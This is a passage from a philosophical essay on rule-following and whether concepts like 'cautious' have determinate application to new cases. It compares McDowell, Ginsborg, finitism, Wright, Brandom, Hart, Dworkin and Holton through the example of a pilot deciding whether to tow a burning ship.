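Croom replies that "too industrious" means industrious beyond what is fitting, so the example depends on the favourable attitude that the word usually carries. More usefully, he distinguishes a thick term's *evaluative point* from its *direction*. To master the term, someone must see that acts of this sort call for some evaluation, but she need not accept that the evaluation should be favourable, or that it should be unfavourable. The shipowner and the instructor therefore need not be talking past each other, because they can share the point of "cautious" while one uses it favourably and the other unfavourably. The distinction also answers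 the suggestion, which Croom takes from J. E. J. Altham, that an outsider could imagine her way into a community's outlook and then coin a neutral word with the same extension. She would have to go on imagining the outlook to apply the neutral word to new cases.

Croom is less convincing about "fat". He points out that Arnold Schwarzenegger weighed 240 to 250 pounds when he competed as a bodybuilder, yet no one would have called him fat. But this shows only that weight is the wrong measure. The proportion of body fat would be a better one, and it is also a description.

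Blackburn seems right that "cautious" carries no fixed attitude, which undermines the simple view that the word is always praise. But it doesn't follow that someone could apply the word to new cases with no idea of what is worth being careful about. The shipowner and the instructor both know which losses people take seriously, and they may rely on that knowledge when they apply the word.

Non-cognitivists can also accept shapelessness. The things that people find funny probably share no pattern that can be stated without mentioning amusement, yet few philosophers infer that laughter detects a property of funniness. A shared reaction could group the cases by itself. Non-cognitivists would then have to give up the idea that a separate description fixes what a word like "cautious" applies to, but they could still hold that the word expresses an attitude. This position would suit Blackburn, who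 thinks people can earn the right to call moral judgements true without supposing that the judgements detect anything. Shapelessness therefore counts against one way of analysing "cautious", and McDowell needs a further argument to show that people who judge the fire are *seeing* how things are.

### Where argument runs out

McDowell calls a case *hard* if people disagree over whether a concept applies and no argument settles it. The pilot might point out that the fire is close to the fuel store, and that fifteen percent is a large risk to take with a town. Her colleague might reply that nobody can control a burning ship on a towline. When their arguments run out, each is likely to say something like "But don't you see?"

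There can seem to be only two possibilities. Perhaps the pilot could in principle state a formula for "cautious" from which her verdict follows. If her colleague rejected it, he would then be using the word differently, and they would have no real disagreement. Or perhaps there is no formula, in which case she is really deciding what to say and is wrong to think that she is applying the concept correctly.

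McDowell thinks this dilemma comes from the myth of the rails. According to the myth, a formula would make her judgment secure without any need for agreement in what strikes people as similar. But people also need that agreement to follow a proof, and it goes unnoticed only because mathematics has no hard cases. He regards the absence of hard cases as a significant fact about mathematics, but denies that it makes mathematics independent of human responses. If relying on shared responses does not rule out correctness in mathematics, it need not rule it out at the quay.

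That is a good argument against the claim that a hard case can't have a correct answer, but a weaker argument that any given hard case has one. McDowell says in a note that he does not mean to suggest that there is always one right answer to the question of what to do, only that a virtuous person should be able to tell what it is when there is one.

The argument doesn't have to end with "don't you see?" A skilful description of the case, or a reminder of what the concept is for, can bring someone to see it differently. The pilot might ask her colleague to imagine explaining to the families in the town why the ship was still there at midnight. Such arguments never force agreement as a proof does, but McDowell counts them as appeals to reason. He also denies that his view entitles people to be confident about every case. If there is something to see, people can miss it, and anyone who knows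 how selfish fantasy distorts her vision has reason to doubt herself.

### Meaning as a basic state

McDowell is often grouped with *irreducibilists*, who answer Kripke's sceptic by saying that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic kind of state that we should not expect to explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or dispositions. Hannah Ginsborg writes in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) that Kripke admits this proposal may be irrefutable but dismisses it as "desperate" because it leaves the nature of the state "completely mysterious". Part of the mystery is how a state of a finite mind could settle the correct answers to an unlimited number of sums.

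His critics reply that he has assumed, without argument, that facts about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind. McDowell regards facts about meaning as "bedrock" and thinks it is a mistake to look for something more fundamental. This reply fits well with Wright's suggestion that people simply remember what they meant. It shifts the burden of proof back to the sceptic, since calling something mysterious doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

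Two difficulties remain, which Ginsborg takes from Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright. First, what someone means has effects, and irreducibilists have not explained how a basic state of meaning could cause anything. Second, meaning resembles a disposition in that someone who means addition will usually answer "125", and a theory that separates meaning from dispositions makes it hard to see why. The view may also be of limited practical use to the pilot. Even if meaning *caution* is a basic state and she is in it, she may be no closer to knowing whether *caution* covers towing a burning ship.

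### The child who says 42

Ginsborg looks for a position between irreducibilism and the dispositional view. She thinks Kripke's critics have missed his assumption that you can be entitled to say "125" only if you have first established that you meant addition. In her view, "125" can be the appropriate thing to say given your past answers, whatever you meant by them.

Suppose a child has learnt to count by twos as she learnt to count by ones, by listening and joining in. Nobody has told her to add two, and she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" She says "42" after "40", and someone asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". She may be surprised and insist that 42 comes next, or belongs there, although she can't cite a rule. Ginsborg calls the kind of appropriateness the child claims *primitive normativity*, because it doesn't depend on recognising a rule that the answer follows.

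She contrasts the child with a parrot that has learnt to say "green" when it sees green things. Even if all the objects in its training were also opaque and inedible, the parrot will say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup, because parrots naturally extend their training that way. The child's natural tendencies likewise explain why she says "42", but the child also takes her answer to be appropriate, which the parrot presumably does not.

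Ginsborg credits the child with this attitude mainly because she thinks it allows an answer to Kripke's sceptic. It would also explain how practice can lead to understanding. If the child had to grasp the rule "add two" before she could count by twos, counting could not be how she came to grasp it. If she were only acquiring a habit like the parrot's, it would be unclear why the habit should lead her to understand anything. On Ginsborg's account, the child can sense that some numbers belong in the series before she grasps the rule, and this sense helps her come to grasp it.

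Ginsborg bases an account of meaning on this idea. You mean addition by "+" if you are disposed to answer with the sum and to take that answer as appropriate in this primitive way. If you forget to carry and say "115", you have departed from what you were disposed to regard as appropriate, so it makes sense to call the answer a mistake. Ginsborg proposes this disposition as the fact about you that the sceptic asked for, which distinguishes meaning plus from meaning quus.

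But another child might feel just as strongly that 43 comes after 40. Ginsborg denies that the two answers are equally good. We find it intuitively obvious that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and she thinks this outweighs any theoretical argument for treating them alike. She treats a harder example the same way. A child who hears "2, 4, 6, 8" and continues "30, 32, 126, 128" may turn out to be listing the neighbours of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed 637 that contain "2, 4, 6, 8". The child is a prodigy, but Ginsborg says that the child owes us an explanation, whereas one who says "10" does not.

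This seems reasonable about numbers, where the intuition is almost universal. Ginsborg admits that only further intuitions of the same kind can justify the claim to appropriateness. She also assumes that the child can think of an answer as appropriate, so her account only partly explains meaning. Her account also helps very little with the fire. The pilot feels that towing is the appropriate way to continue from her 40 decisions, her colleague feels the same about leaving the ship, and neither is like the strange child who says "43". When people with ordinary training divide evenly, Ginsborg has no common intuition to appeal to.

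### Two harbours

McDowell's view faces the same difficulty. Suppose apprentices in one harbour learn caution by studying fires that spread because nobody acted, while apprentices in another study accidents that began with an unnecessary order. When the ship catches fire, every pilot from the first harbour finds it obvious that towing is cautious, and every pilot from the second finds it obvious that it is not. Each group can say that the other lacks the upbringing needed to see the answer. If the correct verdict is visible only from within a practice, it seems we must either say that both groups are right or pick one for no reason.

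The worry could apply to more than harbours. The law of non-contradiction says that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. *Who are we?* (2015) quotes Jonathan Lear, who asks why we should not come to see even this law as one of the "deeply held tribal beliefs of our tribe".

McDowell can begin by rejecting the demand for a neutral judge. We can't prove the rationality of arithmetic to someone who shares none of our responses, but we don't conclude that the pupil who writes 1004 has an equally good claim to be right. Ginsborg cites Bernard Williams's similar argument that we can stay committed to the equal consideration of every human being even after discovering that we can't refute rival outlooks from neutral premises. So the pilots need not give up their convictions merely because others disagree. But this doesn't help us choose between the two groups, because pilots from the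 second harbour can give the same defence.

A better reply is that the pilots of the two harbours have enough in common to learn from each other. They agree about fog, gales and slack water, and they all want ships and crews to survive. McDowell allows that someone can get a sense of how things look to people with a different outlook, without coming to share it, if it is close enough to her own. So the pilots can study each other's accidents. They may also find an explanation of the disagreement that counts more heavily against one side. If the second harbour stopped teaching about fires only because its owners wanted to save on tugs, its pilots can see, by their own standards, that they have a reason to distrust what seems obvious to them.

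If two groups shared too little for any of this, it would be doubtful that both had the concept of caution, and if one lacked it, they would not be contradicting each other. So the reply works when the groups are very close and is not needed when they are very far apart. The difficult case lies in between, where the pilots understand each other, have learnt from each other's accidents, and still disagree. McDowell can consistently say that one group may see what the other misses, though neither can show it. But if equally careful people would find the opposite verdict just as obvious, the fact that towing strikes the pilot as cautious is very little evidence that it is.

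### When towing is cautious, on McDowell's view

On this view, "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" is true if and only if towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do. This follows from uncodifiability, though it sounds empty. Nobody can replace the right-hand side with a statement about percentages, amounts of intervention or anyone's responses without sometimes getting the wrong result. A person who understands caution can explain why towing is or isn't the cautious thing to do for this ship, by pointing to the fuel store or the state of the towline, but she may point to something different for the next one.

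A wise pilot would judge the sentence true if it is true, but McDowell, unlike the dispositionalists, denies that her judgement makes it true. Every pilot in both harbours could therefore be wrong. He also thinks that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so sparing someone's feelings is not kindness in the full sense if it violates another person's rights. Likewise, if the harbour master has good grounds for forbidding the tow, towing could be cautious in the ordinary sense and still not be what a pilot with the virtue of caution would do.

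The view gives no simple answer to whether the truth about the fire was fixed in advance. Nothing independent of the practice had already settled what the pilot should do about the burning ship, yet a pilot who judges well recognises what is correct rather than deciding it. McDowell concedes that there is no sharp line between realising that one's outlook had required something all along and changing the outlook. If the pilot comes to think, on the night of the fire, that caution can mean acting, it may be impossible to say which she has done.

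## The view that correctness is settled as cases arise

McDowell leaves it unclear whether "be cautious" had a correct application to the fire before anybody had thought about burning ships. Other philosophers think it had none until people considered the fire and judged it, and that many other principles are open-ended in the same way.

### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

Someone who says that the cautious course was fixed before the fire broke out might mean that a correct answer already existed, that somebody could have stated a formula from which it followed, or that somebody could have predicted that answer.

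One of these claims can be true while another is false. A short formula determines the 10^30th decimal digit of pi, but nobody can yet say whether it is a 7. If McDowell is right about virtue, a wise pilot can see a correct answer that no formula yields. And a clerk who knows her judges well may foresee how they will rule on a point that no law yet covers, and so foresee an answer that does not yet exist.

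Someone can therefore deny that caution has a formula, and that anyone could have foreseen the fire, and still hold that it was already settled whether towing the ship was cautious. Much of the usual evidence for open-endedness supports only these two denials. Rules have exceptions that nobody can list, and lawmakers cannot see the future, but a new case may still have had a correct answer before anyone judged it. Anyone who thinks that people settle correctness as cases arise has to show that there was no such answer.

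Pagin (2002), in *Rule-following, compositionality and the normativity of meaning*, states the conclusion of Wittgenstein's remarks on rules in this stronger form, that rules do not determine possible cases before speakers have met and decided them. He also points out that this seems to conflict with compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning follows from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together, which we ordinarily assume is true. If no rule covers undecided cases, no rule fixes the meaning of a sentence that nobody has yet used, as was perhaps true of "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" before the night of the fire.

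That would be hard to accept, because people routinely understand new sentences without waiting for anyone to decide what they mean. A defender can reply that this ease shows only that speakers will agree about a sentence once they meet it. Their agreement would be a fact about how they respond, and would not show that the meaning was settled beforehand.

### A finite stock of examples

The most thorough version of the view comes from sociology. Barry Barnes and David Bloor founded the Edinburgh School, which studies how scientists come to accept their beliefs. Since the late 1970s they have developed a theory of meaning they call *meaning finitism*, because people have applied a term to only finitely many things so far, and have only those past uses to guide them when they meet the next one. *Meaning Finitism and Truth* (Kusch 2004) defends the theory.

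*The impossibility of finitism* (Tyfield 2008) quotes a textbook by Barnes, Bloor and John Henry in which a class "is its accepted instances at a given point of time". By that definition, the class of cautious acts on the night of the fire contained the pilot's 40 decisions and whatever else people at the harbour accepted as cautious. It contained neither towing a burning ship nor leaving one at the quay. If the pilots come to accept towing as cautious, it joins the class, and the next pilot has one more example to compare with her own case.

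The textbook sets out five theses. The first three are that the future applications of a term are open-ended, that no classification is beyond challenge, and that people can revise all classifications. The fourth is that successive applications of one term affect each other. Pilots who have called one tow "cautious" will find it easier to call a second one cautious. The fifth is that the applications of different terms affect each other. If pilots start to call delay at the quay "negligent", they will find it harder to call it cautious.

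Finitists expect people's classifications to follow some pattern, and Barnes and Bloor look for the social interests that lead a community to classify a new case one way rather than another. Tug owners earn money from tows, for instance, and insurers may prefer a ship to stay where they can inspect it. A sociologist could use such interests to explain how "cautious" came to cover towing without asking whether towing was cautious.

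Tyfield objects that finitists infer too much from the fact that a rule has no unique meaning that fixes every step. They conclude that its existing meaning does nothing to determine the next step. But if a rule can mean many things, it does not follow that it can mean *anything*. He thinks finitists miss this because they identify a term's meaning with the set of things people have put under it. Such a set could determine its next member only by logic, which either compels a step or leaves it entirely open.

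Tyfield cites the physicist David Mermin, who observed that physicists rarely have too many plausible theories to choose from and usually struggle to find even one. Bloor answered that no theory works perfectly, so somebody still has to explain why scientists prefer one imperfect theory to another. Tyfield thinks this answer changes the subject, because Mermin had said only that good theories are hard to find.

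Tyfield seems right about the inference. The pilots' training left open two serious readings of "be cautious", but it ruled out absurd ones, such as a reading on which a pilot should set fire to the next ship. A finitist could accept this and say that past practice rules out most readings and people have to decide among the few that remain. But this more modest finitist would still have to explain how past cases rule anything out, since a bare list of them is compatible with every continuation.

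### Best opinion

People want answers to exist beforehand partly because rules are supposed to guide them. Wright (2007) says in *Rule-Following without Reasons* that if we follow rules, then presumably they lead. A rule can lead someone only if what it requires is settled before she works it out. But it is hard to say what kind of fact could determine the required response in a situation nobody has yet considered.

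Wright thinks this leaves two options, each with a difficulty. Platonism allows that a whole community of competent speakers could be mistaken, but the platonist has to explain what settles the correct steps and how anyone keeps track of them. The communitarian says that other people's verdicts make a verdict correct, and so faces Blackburn's objection that nobody is left to correct the community.

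Wright's own doubts began with his 1980 book on Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics, where he asked what it takes for a statement to be *investigation-independent*, meaning that its truth is settled whether or not anyone ever looks into it. Suppose a sealed crate containing a square box is lost at sea and never opened. If we think the box is square all the same, we think that anyone who looked at it and kept to the meaning of "square" would have to call it square. That presupposes that the meaning of the word already extends to a box nobody has seen. If a word's meaning does not extend to cases we have not yet judged, we have no right to presuppose this.

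He later looked for a position between platonism and communitarianism, using a distinction that Ramírez Calle, in *Different Ways to Follow Rules?*, applies to ethics. Some judgements are *extension-reflecting*. They track properties that things have anyway, so even the best judges could be wrong. Others are *extension-determining*, which means that the best opinion about whether a term applies makes it true that it applies. Shape is the standard example of the first kind and colour of the second. The extension-determining kind can be written as a conditional:

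If conditions C hold, then x is red if and only if a suitable observer judges that x is red.

A statement of the same form might be true of shapes, because people in good conditions usually judge them correctly. The difference is in what explains the match. A good thermometer matches the temperature of the room because it responds to it, whereas the fall of an auctioneer's hammer matches the sale of a painting because it completes the sale. Wright also requires C to be described in definite terms, not just as "whatever it takes to be right", and without already relying on which things fall under the term.

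Wright's conditional by itself fits two readings. The first is the dispositional view again, on which the answer existed before the fire because of what the best judges *would* say. The answer comes into being with the case only on the second reading, where its truth depends on verdicts that people *actually* reach. The difference is large for the pilot, because on the second reading towing was neither cautious nor incautious until somebody suitable had judged it.

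Ramírez Calle adds that whether opinion determines a term's extension is a separate question from whether the term's meaning is open to development. Opinion may determine what counts as red even though the meaning of "red" is still open to refinement. She thinks that words for virtues and vices are not open in this way. On her account, people have a standard for what they want to expect from everyone in dealing with one another, and they work out that a certain kind of behaviour meets it. The moral word then attaches to that kind of behaviour, and children can apply it without knowing why the behaviour is good. To change the word's application, somebody would have to show that the original calculation was mistaken.

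If she is right, moral words are less open-ended than "red" or "tiger", though most people in this debate assume the opposite. Her account would fit a harbour whose pilots had once asked whether caution was valuable because it lowers danger or because it avoids meddling, and had settled on one answer. Nothing in the record suggests that the pilot or anybody else had asked. If nobody did, the calculation never distinguished the two kinds of behaviour, and there is no earlier answer to consult.

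### A line of judges

In Robert Brandom's model, earlier cases constrain later ones without settling them. He imagines a common law system with no statutes, in which a judge must justify each ruling by precedent. Past rulings therefore have authority over her, but she also chooses which ones matter and says what matters about them. Her ruling then becomes a precedent, and later judges decide how much authority it has.

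The judge gives her reasons by telling a history of the concept. She treats some earlier rulings as steps towards the principle she states and sets others aside as errors, so the principle appears to have been implicit all along. Her successor may tell the history differently. Brandom thinks a judge both finds and makes the content of a concept. He means this to apply to concepts in general, with legal ones as the clearest illustration.

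Suppose the first judge to consider the burning ship takes the tanker in the fog as her leading case. She says that what mattered there was the danger of moving, and rules that towing was cautious. She could instead have started from the awkward turn that the pilot put off until slack water, and said that what mattered was not acting before one had to. Once she has ruled, the next judge has less freedom. To say that another burning ship should have stayed at the quay, he must find a relevant difference, such as the absence of a fuel store nearby.

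Unlike the finitists' list of accepted instances, this model explains how the past constrains anyone. The past constrains a judge through the reasons she must offer to people who can reject them. She can also be wrong, because she cannot certify her own ruling.

This view's weakness is that a precedent constrains a judge only as far as later judges are prepared to recognise. If ten judges in succession each misread the one before, it is hard to find anything in the model that makes the tenth reading a misreading. Brandom can reply that an eleventh judge may correct them, and that no judge ever has the last word. This keeps the question open, which is weaker than supplying a standard that the ten judges had failed to meet.

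Real courts also have appeals, hierarchies and published reports, which the idealised line of judges lacks, and surely some of the pressure on a judge comes from these institutions. *Semantic normativity and the objectivity of legal argumentation* addresses the harder remaining question of whether the meaning of a legal norm can constrain judges when loose language leaves them discretion.

### Vehicles in the park

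The most influential account of that looseness comes from Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had worked closely with Wittgenstein. In "Verifiability" (1945) he considers the word "gold". Chemists can define gold precisely, but a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new kind of radiation. The definition does not settle whether that substance is gold, and if chemists amended it, another surprise could still arise. Waismann calls this *open texture* and distinguishes it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over many shades. Nobody hesitates over actual gold, but a case could always arise over which they would. More precise rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because no rule can exclude every unforeseen case.

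H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal philosophy. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's bicycle or an electrically powered toy car. Hart says that a general rule has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of surrounding cases that the rule does not settle, where a judge has to choose.

Hart gives two reasons for thinking lawmakers cannot avoid this. They do not know all the combinations of facts that will arise, and partly for that reason their aims are indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, but until somebody invented the toy car, they did not have to decide how much quiet they would give up for children's games.

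The first of these reasons concerns only what people can foresee. The second goes further, because if the lawmakers' purpose did not extend to weighing quiet against play, a judge who knew that purpose perfectly still could not use it to decide about the toy car. The pilot's case seems very similar. In all 40 of her decisions, reducing danger and leaving things alone went together, so neither she nor her teachers ever had to decide which they cared about more. This looks like the best argument that caution had no settled application to the fire. It depends on how she learned the principle, and does not require a general theory that meanings cover only past cases.

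### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges just choose when the rules don't settle a case. One of his favourite examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him a large inheritance. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin points out that the judges treated this principle as already part of the law, though the statute didn't mention it, and did not claim to be filling a gap with their own preferences.

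Dworkin argues that a judge should look for the verdict that follows from the best justification of the law as a whole. That justification must fit enough of the past decisions and, among those that fit, present the law in the best moral light. He imagines a judge called Hercules who has unlimited time and ability to find it. Ordinary judges will disagree about what Hercules would find, and none of them can prove their view, but one side still has a right to win. Dworkin therefore accepts that no formula gives the answers and that they can't all be foreseen, but he still holds that the answer existed before the judge decided the case.

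He also objects that the view makes some punishments unfair. Suppose a tribunal suspends the pilot's licence for towing the ship out incautiously. If the tribunal was free to decide whether her action counted as incautious, it punished her for breaking a requirement it created after she acted.

Fit doesn't settle the fire case, because both versions of the pilot's principle fit the whole record. The choice depends on which version makes better sense of caring about caution, and Dworkin would expect a careful judge to find that one does. He accepted that two answers could in theory tie, but thought this would be very rare in a legal system with many statutes and decisions. Forty decisions by one pilot provide much less material, so Dworkin's argument is less persuasive for a rule someone has adopted for herself than for the law of New York, unless she may draw on everything people have ever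 thought about caution and danger.

Disagreement among judges does not show that hard cases lack right answers. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, quotes a practising lawyer who says that nothing matters more in court than knowing which judge will decide the case. Holton replies that one can often predict what philosophers or scientists will say about a controversial claim from their other opinions, and nobody infers that science has no right answers. Even a correlation between judges' decisions and their morals and politics would prove little, because people who are good at moral reasoning may also be good at working out a difficult law. He still suspects that some hard cases have no right answer, because if law is made by people, there may be places where they have not made any.

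### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Hart noticed a second way in which rules are incomplete, unrelated to vague words. Suppose someone promises to visit a friend, but on the day, keeping the promise would mean abandoning a person who is dangerously ill. It is clear both that she made a promise and that she need not keep it. Hart denies that this makes promising a matter of discretion, because he holds that a rule ending with the word "unless" is still a rule.

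He does not say how the "unless" should end. A complete list of exceptions is impossible if the exceptions are endless, as he supposes. But "keep your promises unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton's solution is to add a clause that he calls "That's it", which says something about other principles without listing them. The rule against killing then reads:

For every act x, if x is a killing, and That's it, then x is wrong.

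"That's it" means that no true moral rule combines with the facts to give an argument that *supersedes* the one containing the clause. One argument supersedes another if it uses all the facts the other relies on and at least one more, and reaches an incompatible verdict. For example, "this was a killing in self-defence, so it was not wrong" supersedes "this was a killing, so it was wrong". The verdict changes again if the killing was unnecessary for the defence, again if the killer did not know that it was unnecessary, and once more if he could have known by taking proper care.

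The series may have no end, but Holton points out that an argument fails only if the facts in a superseding argument actually hold. If the killing was not in self-defense and there was no other excuse, it was wrong, however many other excuses are possible.

We can treat the pilot's principle the same way: if an option has the lower chance of grave loss, and That's it, then it is cautious. If the tug's crew had needed to enter the smoke without masks, some further principle might have defeated the argument for towing. If nothing like that was true, towing was cautious, even before anyone had thought about burning ships. On this view, a new case can have a correct answer even though no one has a complete formula or foresaw the case. But the view helps only once we know which principle the pilot had, since "That's it" can be attached just as easily to "intervene least."

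Law raises a problem for Holton that morality does not. He thinks of moral truths as already existing and unlimited in number, but people have made only finitely many legal rules, so in principle someone could list every exception the law now contains. He answers by considering the law from the judge's position. Suppose no court has ever dealt with a theft committed under duress. A judge who meets one can distinguish it from earlier thefts and acquit, and her ruling creates the exception at the moment she relies on it. Although an observer could completely describe the law at any instant, the judge cannot regard it as fixed while she is deciding, because there is no complete list of the rules she might legitimately make.

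If every legal rule has an open-ended exception, and so does every rule about when to make exceptions, a judge could apparently decide any case in any way and remain within the rules. Holton thinks that judges' attitudes prevent this. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that its own precedents bound it, and in 1966 it announced that they no longer did. The 1898 ruling could not have created respect for precedent from nothing, because judges who lacked that respect would have had no reason to follow the ruling. Judges already felt some obligation to follow earlier decisions, and the ruling made that sense of obligation firmer and more exact.

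This appeals to a practice, much as Wittgenstein did, to stop a regress very like the one in which every rule needs another rule to interpret it. But Holton separates the claim that judges *feel* bound from the claim that they *are* bound. Judges' attitudes explain why they do not decide cases just as they please, but those attitudes may still leave many cases undetermined.

### Two tribunals

Suppose the pilot tows the ship out. A tribunal reviews her decision and rules that towing was the cautious choice. Six years later another tribunal, dealing with a second fire, overrules the first tribunal. It accepts the same figures of 2% and 15% but says a cautious pilot would have left the ship at the quay.

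On the finitist view, the pilot had applied her principle neither correctly nor incorrectly before either ruling, because the accepted instances of caution included neither course. For the same reason, the first ruling was not wrong when the tribunal made it. It added towing to the accepted instances, and the second tribunal removed it. People may now say that the first tribunal made a mistake, but "mistake" also has only the applications that people have given it, so they are extending the word to a new case rather than discovering an old error.

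Hart would first ask whether the case lay in the rule's penumbra or its core. If it was in the penumbra, the first tribunal made a permissible choice and the second replaced it with another. The earlier choice may have been unwise, but it was not legally mistaken, and the pilot had broken no rule. If the case was in the core, the first tribunal may simply have been wrong. Hart compares a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but he can still misapply the scoring rule, because the rule, rather than his decision, determines the correct score. Likewise, a ruling on caution can be wrong from the start even if it stands for six years.

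Dworkin would say that at most one tribunal was right, and that whether the pilot had acted as caution required was settled before either tribunal sat. Holton's account gives the same result for morality, but law is more complicated. If the second tribunal created the rule that superseded the first ruling, that rule did not exist six years earlier, and the first tribunal's argument was good at the time. But Holton allows that legal rules can contain moral requirements such as "due care", and if the first tribunal misjudged one of those, it may have been wrong even then.

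If best opinion determines what is cautious, we need to know how each tribunal reached its verdict. If the first relied on a tide table for the wrong month, it did not meet the conditions for best opinion and its ruling does not count. But if both tribunals were fully informed, careful and experienced, Wright's conditional would make towing both cautious and not cautious. Then either the description of good conditions has left something out, or best opinion does not determine whether towing is cautious in this case. Under Wright's requirement on C, a defender cannot assume that conditions were worse in whichever tribunal gave the wrong answer.

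On Brandom's model, each tribunal must present its ruling as what caution had always required. The first says that the pilot met that requirement. The second rules that she acted wrongly, so it must also say that the first tribunal misunderstood the precedents. A third may restore the original verdict. Each tribunal is entitled to its history of the precedents at the time it writes it, and no one can compare these histories from a position outside the series of rulings.

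Later events often make new descriptions of earlier ones true without altering anything that took place at the time. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody could have known that year that a thirty-year war had begun, because that depended on what happened over the next three decades. It can seem absurd that a ruling should affect whether somebody acted cautiously six years earlier, but in this way it is quite ordinary.

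But nobody had to use the description "the beginning of a war" as a guide when the war began, whereas the pilot was trying to be cautious, and a ruling six years away could not help her. If there was no answer on the night, she was deciding how her principle should continue more than following it. That may be an accurate account of her position, but it doesn't mean she could do as she liked. She could still consider the earlier cases honestly or ignore them, and a tribunal could reasonably blame her for ignoring them whichever way it ruled on the tow.

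### The unsounded rock

McDowell's "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" contains an objection to Wright that threatens every version of the view. Suppose a rock lies nine metres below the surface in a part of the harbour where nobody has ever measured the depth. We think that it is nine metres down whatever people may say about it. That makes sense only if "nine metres down" already applies to the rock or fails to. If the phrase has no correct application until somebody gives a verdict, there is nothing for the verdict to get right. McDowell concludes that if we give up investigation-independence, we lose meaning as well as a philosophical picture of objectivity. To mean something by a sentence is to commit oneself to its being correct in some circumstances and incorrect in others, and there is no such commitment if circumstances settle nothing until people speak.

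Finitists can reply that only the classification of the rock has yet to be decided. As Tyfield points out, Barnes and Bloor do not deny that the world is a certain way regardless of what anyone knows. McDowell answers that nobody can say what the rock is like without using some classification. If all classifications are equally unsettled, the finitist can only refer to a world about which nothing in particular is true.

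McDowell also thinks that the original puzzle is not a real one. He suggests that asking how a rule can require something in a case nobody has considered is like asking what gives a geometrical figure its shape. Having that shape is part of being that figure, just as requiring those steps is part of being that rule. Wright replies that this leaves the question unanswered in another form. Someone can make a figure by drawing it, but it is still unclear how they could make something that contains instructions for an unlimited range of situations they never think about.

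Wright also offered best opinion as a way to allow that a whole community could be mistaken, without returning to platonism. If pilots everywhere relied on a false theory of how fire spreads, all their verdicts could be wrong, because none of them would have judged in good conditions. He also works with a thinner notion of truth than McDowell's, which does not require truth to be independent of investigation.

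This meets part of the objection. Best opinion can explain how a consensus might be wrong, but not how a rock could be nine metres down if no one ever measures it, unless we go back to what people *would* say. Wright has elsewhere treated judgements about shape and size as extension-reflecting, which suggests that he would not want to explain the rock's depth by best opinion. It is sensible to limit the claim to terms like "cautious" and treat the correct application of "nine metres" as independent of investigation.

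A general argument about rules cannot easily be confined to words like "cautious". If meaning never extends beyond past verdicts, that applies to "nine metres" too. Hart's argument from indeterminate aims avoids this problem. The fire forced the pilot to choose between two purposes that had previously coincided, but an unsounded rock does not force such a choice on sailors, because they have always used "nine metres" with the same fixed purpose.

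The factorial is an example from mathematics of a term whose application was settled for whole numbers but open for fractions. The factorial of 5 is 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, but this rule gives no value for one half, because counting down from one half never reaches 1. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler extended the factorial to fractions, giving one half a factorial of about 0.886. Infinitely many other functions agree with the factorial on every whole number and give a different value for one half. Mathematicians have since proved that Euler's is the only one that keeps the rule for getting from each factorial to the next and also satisfies a certain condition of smooth growth. Someone had to decide to impose that condition, and until then the factorial of one half had no value, even though 5! was already 120.

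So a term can lack an answer for some cases without losing its meaning for the rest. There could be a definite answer about what counts as "cautious" in fog, in a gale, or when a pilot runs through a crowded ferry lane to save ten minutes, but none in the case of the fire. This limited version of the view survives McDowell's objection. It is less clear that the unrestricted version does, whether it comes from finitism or Wright's early doubts.

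### When the sentence becomes true

On this view, "Towing the ship out is the cautious thing to do" is true if and only if towing is cautious according to the judgements that settle how "cautious" applies to the case. Until there are such judgements, the sentence is neither true nor false. If the ship had sunk before anyone thought about what to do, and nobody had considered it afterwards, the sentence would have stayed neither true nor false.

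The versions differ over whose judgements these are. For a finitist, they are the judgements the community currently accepts, so the sentence became true with the first ruling and stopped being true with the second. For Wright, best opinion determines the extension, so a verdict counts only if those who gave it were well placed to judge. For Brandom, the sentence is true according to the latest judge, subject to correction by the next. The woman's objection to her neighbours' wages is weakest on the finitist version, since "these wages are fair" is true for as long as the neighbours' classification stands. Her objection is stronger if their verdict must meet Wright's conditions, as it was on the dispositional view.

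On the limited version, past practice already makes some sentences about caution true and others false, and people's judgements settle only the sentences it leaves open. The sentence about the fire is left open if nothing in the pilot's training, or in the reasons for valuing caution, favours one of her two principles. In that case, when she says on the quay that towing is the cautious thing to do, she is proposing a way to continue the practice, and others can accept her proposal or give reasons to reject it. What she says is not yet true or false, and her verdict alone can't make it true, because then whatever seemed right to her would be right.

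## Whether learning from finitely many cases requires a pattern

The pilot learnt the word "cautious" from a limited number of examples, and she can now apply it to ships and weather that her teachers never mentioned. Some philosophers think this ability is evidence that there is a correct answer about whether the word applies to the burning ship. If people can learn a word from a few dozen cases and use it properly in thousands of others, all those cases presumably share something, which the burning ship either has or lacks.

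How a learner arrives at a rule is a separate question from what makes it the rule she ought to follow. A child may learn her multiplication tables from a song, but the song is not why seven eights are 56. Research on learning mostly concerns the first question, but philosophers have sometimes used it to draw conclusions about what makes a verdict correct.

### The argument from competence

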